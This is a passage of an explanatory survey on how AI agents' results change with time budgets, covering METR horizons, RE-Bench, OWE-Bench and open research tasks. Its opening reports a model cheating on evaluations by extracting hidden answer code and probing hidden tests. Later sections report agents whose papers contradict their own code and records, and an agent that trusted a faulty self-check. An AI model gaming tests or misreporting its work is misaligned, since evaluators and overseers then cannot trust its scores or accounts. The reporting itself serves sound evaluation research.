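A month later, cheating made the horizon hard to estimate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR estimates the horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores such runs. The lowest figure must come from counting every cheat as a failure and the highest from counting every cheat as a success, so most of this 24-fold range comes from the choice of scoring. Neither extreme is satisfactory. Counting cheats as failures ignores the skill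 needed to break into a test, while counting them as successes relies on the time people needed to solve the task honestly, since nobody timed people on breaking in.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The human times for the longest tasks are again estimates, so the worry about untimed tasks applies here too.

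In the same update, the models did much worse on work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and most of METR's original collection consists of such problems. Models may therefore improve faster on that collection than on work that can't be checked automatically.

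The meaning of a horizon also becomes less clear as the tasks get longer. People rarely work alone for months, and METR's author notes that none of the tasks he was writing about involves going back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon could mean that a machine can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or that it needs no guidance. Forecasts that extend the trend also have this problem, but a bigger one is that they depend on how quickly the doublings are assumed to speed up. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that assumption moves the date of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to show which assumption is right.

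### Success on a company's own tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating each range as a single length in the middle and fitting a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That would be a doubling roughly every five months, though two points are very few for a curve, and the horizon would still be far below a working week.

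Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates for current models on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those estimates come from converting models' scores on a general index of AI ability into hours, not from METR's own measurements. Part of the gap is also to be expected, because people who know their own projects need less time than METR's contractors. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the upper end of the estimate Naam cites, a factor of three or four remains, and messier work is the obvious explanation.

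He concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about real work. They do overstate how much of a researcher's day a model can take over, but growth at OpenAI looks slow mainly by his 80% standard. At 50%, it is not very different from METR's trend. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied widely with the type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a model's training to 35% on launching the training and 25% on writing code to run finished models.

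## How results change when machines and people get more time

A *performance curve* plots how the quality of a result changes as an agent or a person gets more time. We need one to know what the same worker would have achieved with a tenth of the time or ten times as much, because a success rate on tasks of a given length is a single measurement.

Suppose a machine and an engineer both plan delivery routes for a warehouse, and an examiner scores their plans out of 100.

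| Time budget | Machine | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 65 | 50 |
| 16 hours | 68 | 70 |
| 64 hours | 70 | 85 |

A lead at one time limit is weak evidence about who leads at another. The machine leads by 40 points with one hour, but the engineer overtakes it shortly before 16 hours and leads by 15 points with 64 hours. A tester who can only pay for one-hour sessions won't see this change.

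The speed ratio also depends on the quality level at which the two times are compared. The machine reaches a score of 50 in 15 minutes and the engineer reaches it in four hours, so the machine is 16 times as fast. The machine takes 64 hours to reach a score of 70 and the engineer takes 16, so the engineer is four times as fast at that score.

If faster hardware let the machine run four times as fast, it would do in one hour what now takes it four, and each of its scores would move up a row in the table. It would have 65 points after one hour instead of 60, and it would tie with the engineer at 16 hours. At 64 hours it would still be far behind, unless its curve rose sharply beyond the range of the table. Extra speed improves the result only while the curve is still rising; after that, the machine produces the same plan sooner.

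The argument that a human mind run faster would be superhuman depends on extra thinking time staying productive. A performance curve is one way to measure whether it does.

### People and AI agents on the same clock

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how the results of both machines and people change with more time, though its findings are now dated. It tested AI agents and 61 human experts on seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as making a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent.

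The human result at 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so no expert spent 32 hours on one problem. The agents' time was also split up. Some agents did best with many half-hour attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones, so 32 hours could mean 64 separate attempts. The right-hand end of both curves therefore shows how results change with more total labour time when someone can pick the best attempt, not what happens when one worker stays with a problem for four times as long.

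The fourfold lead at two hours also needs careful interpretation. An expert who spends the first hour reading unfamiliar code has little to show after two hours, and dividing the machine's score by a low human score gives a large ratio. Experts who expect eight hours will probably also start differently from those given two.

The agents in that comparison used models from 2024, when METR's time horizon for the best models was under an hour. Current models would presumably stay ahead of the experts for much longer, and might not fall behind within 32 hours. But nobody seems to have published a repeat that gives current models and people the same amount of time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent experiments whose developers report that agents beat a human result, for example at making a small language model train faster.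 A single human result doesn't show how well people would do with more time.

### Eight time limits on OWE-Bench

The performance curves for current AI models are much better known. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, including designing an electric aircraft, finding cheaper designs for concrete buildings, and using seismic records to locate the earthquakes in a sequence. The time limits run from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied starting solution, and 100 is a ceiling meant to represent what current technology allows. Agents can test their work on example cases but are scored on unseen ones.

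Six models attempted every task at eight limits. The table gives the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Share of the full limit | Time on an eight-hour task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 4 minutes | 8.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 1/64 | 8 minutes | 11.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 1/32 | 15 minutes | 14.7 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
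| 1/16 | 30 minutes | 21.1 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| 1/8 | 1 hour | 27.6 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| 1/4 | 2 hours | 32.3 | 34.1 | 8.7 |
| 1/2 | 4 hours | 38.6 | 43.5 | 9.6 |
| Full | 8 hours | 44.2 | 54.6 | 12.4 |

All six models scored higher each time the limit doubled. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one, the two were about level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. These scores are averages over 26 very different tasks. At the full limit, Fable 5.2 did better on only 16 of them, and the 95% interval for its lead was about 4 to 17 points.

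The early part of Fable 5.2's curve is a poor predictor of the rest. Its first two doublings add a total of 6 points. At that rate, it would have scored about 24 at the full limit, less than half its actual score. Estimates made by extending these curves beyond the full limit could be just as far off, in either direction.

The speed ratio between the two models reverses at higher scores, as in the invented example. Astra needs 1/32 of the limit to score 14.7, and Fable 5.2 needs 1/16 to score 14.3, so Astra is about twice as fast at that level. To score about 44, Astra needs the full limit and Fable 5.2 needs half of it, so Fable 5.2 is about twice as fast.

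DeepSeek's shallow curve shows how little a weaker model can gain from even an enormous speed-up. DeepSeek gained about 11 points over seven doublings, and Astra beat its best average in a thirty-second of the time. At its average rate of gain, DeepSeek would need 26 more doublings to match Fable 5.2, or a speed-up of about 70 million times. At the better rate of its last doubling, it would need 15, or a speed-up of about 30,000 times. Both figures are extrapolations rather than predictions, because nobody knows whether the curve keeps this shape, and DeepSeek used only 56% of the full limit.

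A faster model is also not quite equivalent to a longer time limit. At the longer limits, Claude models spend about half their time waiting for commands to finish, so by Amdahl's law, doubling the model's speed would shorten a run by only a quarter. The GPT models keep working while commands run in the background, which probably helps explain why they do so well when time is short.

The models also rank differently by tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or cost than by time. At the full limit, Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens per attempt, and Astra used 89 million. Astra scores higher than Fable 5.2 at every token count that Astra's runs reach. GPT-6.1 Sol, also from OpenAI, gets the highest score for any spending between about 33 cents and $50 per attempt.

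These results don't compare machines with people. Cole and colleagues warn that the scores "are not percentages of human capability", and a human engineer with eight hours might score 20 or 90. Some ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set, but most are estimates, some of which may be out of reach. The test makers also rejected tasks on which a leading model already came two-thirds of the way to the ceiling, which partly explains the low scores.

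### Being told there is more time

A time limit can change the result even when the worker never reaches it. Cole and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the aircraft task 48 times with a stated limit of eight hours, and compared the results with runs limited to four. The runs with the longer limit scored 14 points higher, although 38 of the 48 finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, Opus usually stopped after about an hour. On a storm-surge forecasting task, the runs with the longer limit scored 7 points higher, and most of them also finished within the shorter limit.

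Opus reads its deadline early and adjusts its pace to it. On the aircraft task, it uses up its twelve test flights faster when the deadline it reads is shorter. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether its limit was eight or sixteen hours.

The meaning of a four-hour score can therefore depend on whether the worker expected to stop then. People pace themselves too, so taking their two-hour results from the middle of a longer session may underrate what they would deliver by a two-hour deadline. For the AI agents, at least, the planned time limit made little difference on the two tasks where Cole and colleagues could check it. Runs given half the time ended about where full-length runs stood at their halfway point.

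### One long run or several short ones

Many claims that machines can do years of work in hours depend on running many copies in parallel. For a few tasks, researchers have measured whether parallel work is as good as serial work, such as whether four copies running for one hour do as well as one copy running for four hours.

Cole and colleagues compared one run at the full time limit with two separate runs at half the limit each, using two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on five tasks. After the two shorter runs, the model submitted whichever result scored better on the example cases. They repeated the comparison 48 times for each combination of task and model, for a total of 1,440 runs. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full one, and choosing the better of two recovered 4.0 of those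 points. If the choice had been made using the final scores, the better half-length run would still have scored 3.4 points lower than the full one.

The margin was 13 points for training a language model to handle longer texts, 7 or 8 for the building and aircraft designs, and almost zero for the other two tasks. The test covered only a split into two, so it doesn't show how 64 short runs would compare with one long one. But it suggests that the 32-hour human result in *RE-Bench*, which combines eight-hour attempts, may underestimate what one expert would do with 32 hours.

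Another experiment tested whether a new run could improve on an earlier run's result. On two of the tasks, concrete buildings and the layout of a program's code in memory, a new run of the same model received the finished result of a full-length run and one more hour, but none of the first run's notes or reasoning. The extra hour added half a point on average, with an interval from −1.0 to 2.0. Returns were already falling during full runs on these tasks, where the second quarter adds about 9 points and the last quarter about 2. But the small gain doesn't prove that the models could improve no further. Cole and colleagues point out that they measured an hour given to a new run, which is different from a longer run, because the new run has to work out what the previous one had already tried.

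Extra time gave much larger gains in a test of how well agents write tasks for training AI models. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to write one new task that a particular model solves sometimes but not always. The agent built on the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. An agent can find out how hard a draft is for the other model only by having that model try it, and the longer limit left time to do this and adjust the draft.

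A usable task cost about the same with either time limit, $11.88 with the short one and $12.62 with the long one, so someone who just wants a large number of tasks gains nothing from longer runs. Longer runs do look better for someone who needs one particular task. Short runs produced a usable task about 19% of the time, and long runs about 60%. A long run lasted 139 minutes on average, about as long as three short runs, but at least one of those three would succeed only 46% of the time if their chances were independent.

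All these curves are averages, and individual curves are less regular. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) gave ten models 4, 10 and 20 minutes on four data-science competitions. Scores rose with time on average, but only 23 of the 40 individual curves rose or held steady throughout. The agents' instructions also changed with the time limit, so even the average rise may not be due to time alone.

### Research that has no score to improve

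Engineering tasks like these give an agent something to measure, but open research questions often don't, and the evidence that longer runs help with those questions is much weaker.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 of these problems, with no time limit, and could restart up to five times if their work was incomplete. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. An AI judge found that 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the highest-scoring of the nine agents, so the ranking deserves some caution.

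Longer runs were not associated with better papers. Lee and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, which is 1 if the longer of two runs always does better, −1 if it always does worse, and 0 if there is no tendency. Somers' D was about −0.3 for different agents working on the same problem. For the same agent on different problems, it was −0.02 for integrity and −0.06 for the scientists' other conditions, neither reliably different from zero.

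This doesn't contradict the engineering results, because here the agents decided when to stop. The slowest agents were also among the weakest, which accounts for much of the −0.3. A single agent may also work longer on a problem because it is harder, and score lower for the same reason. Testing whether more time helps requires giving the same agent different time limits on the same problem, which Cole and colleagues did but Lee and colleagues did not.

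Extra hours might be wasted if an agent is too easily satisfied with its own checks, as it was in 58 of 64 runs whose logs Lee and colleagues read closely. One agent planned a set of experiments, accidentally left four off the schedule, and then wrote a program to confirm that everything on the schedule was finished. The program reported 41 out of 41. The agent kept trusting that program in later reviews, so another day of reviewing would not have turned up the missing experiments.

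Kirgis and colleagues found something similar when they gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for computing. The papers' original authors graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

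Both agents stopped after spending less than half of the $3,000 budget. One had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The researchers had set a minimum of 48 hours before writing could begin, but a second AI agent could waive it. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether those aims were achievable. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and they responded mostly by adding caveats.

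The agents therefore had time and money left but did not use them to produce better research. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Newer models have since surpassed both models, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work.

The comparison with the human authors is also uneven, because they had worked on their questions for months. Nobody asked what they had after six days, and it might not have been a publishable paper either. With only one result for each group, at very different times, we can say that the agents did not do months of good research in six days, but not which group would do better with equal time.

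Feedback is a likely reason for the contrast with engineering, since extra time helps a worker who can tell whether the latest change was an improvement. Two of the engineering tasks offer weak evidence for this. When agents had to fill in cloudy patches in satellite images, their scores on the example cases were no better than chance at identifying the better of two attempts, and halving their time lowered their score by only about one point. On the language-model task, where example scores were a better guide, halving the time lowered it by 18 points. Two tasks can't prove the explanation, but it also fits what happened when Cole and colleagues told agents to spend an extra hour checking each change. The checks used the same example cases the agents already had, and the final scores did not improve.

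### Results that matter more than the time they took

If a machine produces something that people have not managed in a long time, the result itself is the evidence, and it is just as good however long the machine took.

In a standing Anthropic test, a model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure how fast the code runs, not how fast Claude worked.

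The gap is too big to be explained by a slightly slow researcher. But the human data ends after one working day, and nobody has reported what a specialist or a team of specialists would reach in a month. The result therefore supports the claim that Claude is better at this task than a skilled researcher given a day. It doesn't show that people couldn't match the result in any realistic amount of time, which is what the time-free standard requires. The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured by speedup or by running time saved. A 4-fold speedup cuts running time by 75%, and a 52-fold speedup cuts it by 98%.

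Anthropic reported these figures about its own models. Passing the checks also does not guarantee that code will work on new cases. On *OWE-Bench*, one in seven software attempts passed every check on the example cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. Independent engineers could settle this by running the faster code on cases that Claude had not seen. The result would still cover only one well-defined task, whose goal and measure of success were fixed in advance.

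Open mathematical problems allow a comparison with a much stronger human effort. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, many of them still unanswered. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 open ones on a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 across all attempts. No mathematician was known to have solved them, so the model is, in a sense, being compared with all of humanity, which has had decades to work on them.

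Those decades, however, are elapsed time, not time spent working. A problem can stay open for 50 years because the best people in the field have failed to solve it, or because few people have spent much time on it. Unless we know roughly how long people worked on a problem, we can't tell which kind the machine solved, and a specialist who started on it tomorrow might solve it in a month. The two totals also measure different things. Two out of 68 is a success rate of 3% on a stated budget, while five is the total after people kept trying, which makes it more like the best of many attempts.

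A set of open problems also leaves out every problem mathematicians have already solved, including many of Erdős's own. METR's tasks have the opposite bias, since people can do all of them. A machine that solves an open problem has done something people had not, but a test made up only of problems people haven't solved can't show whether machines or people are better at mathematics.
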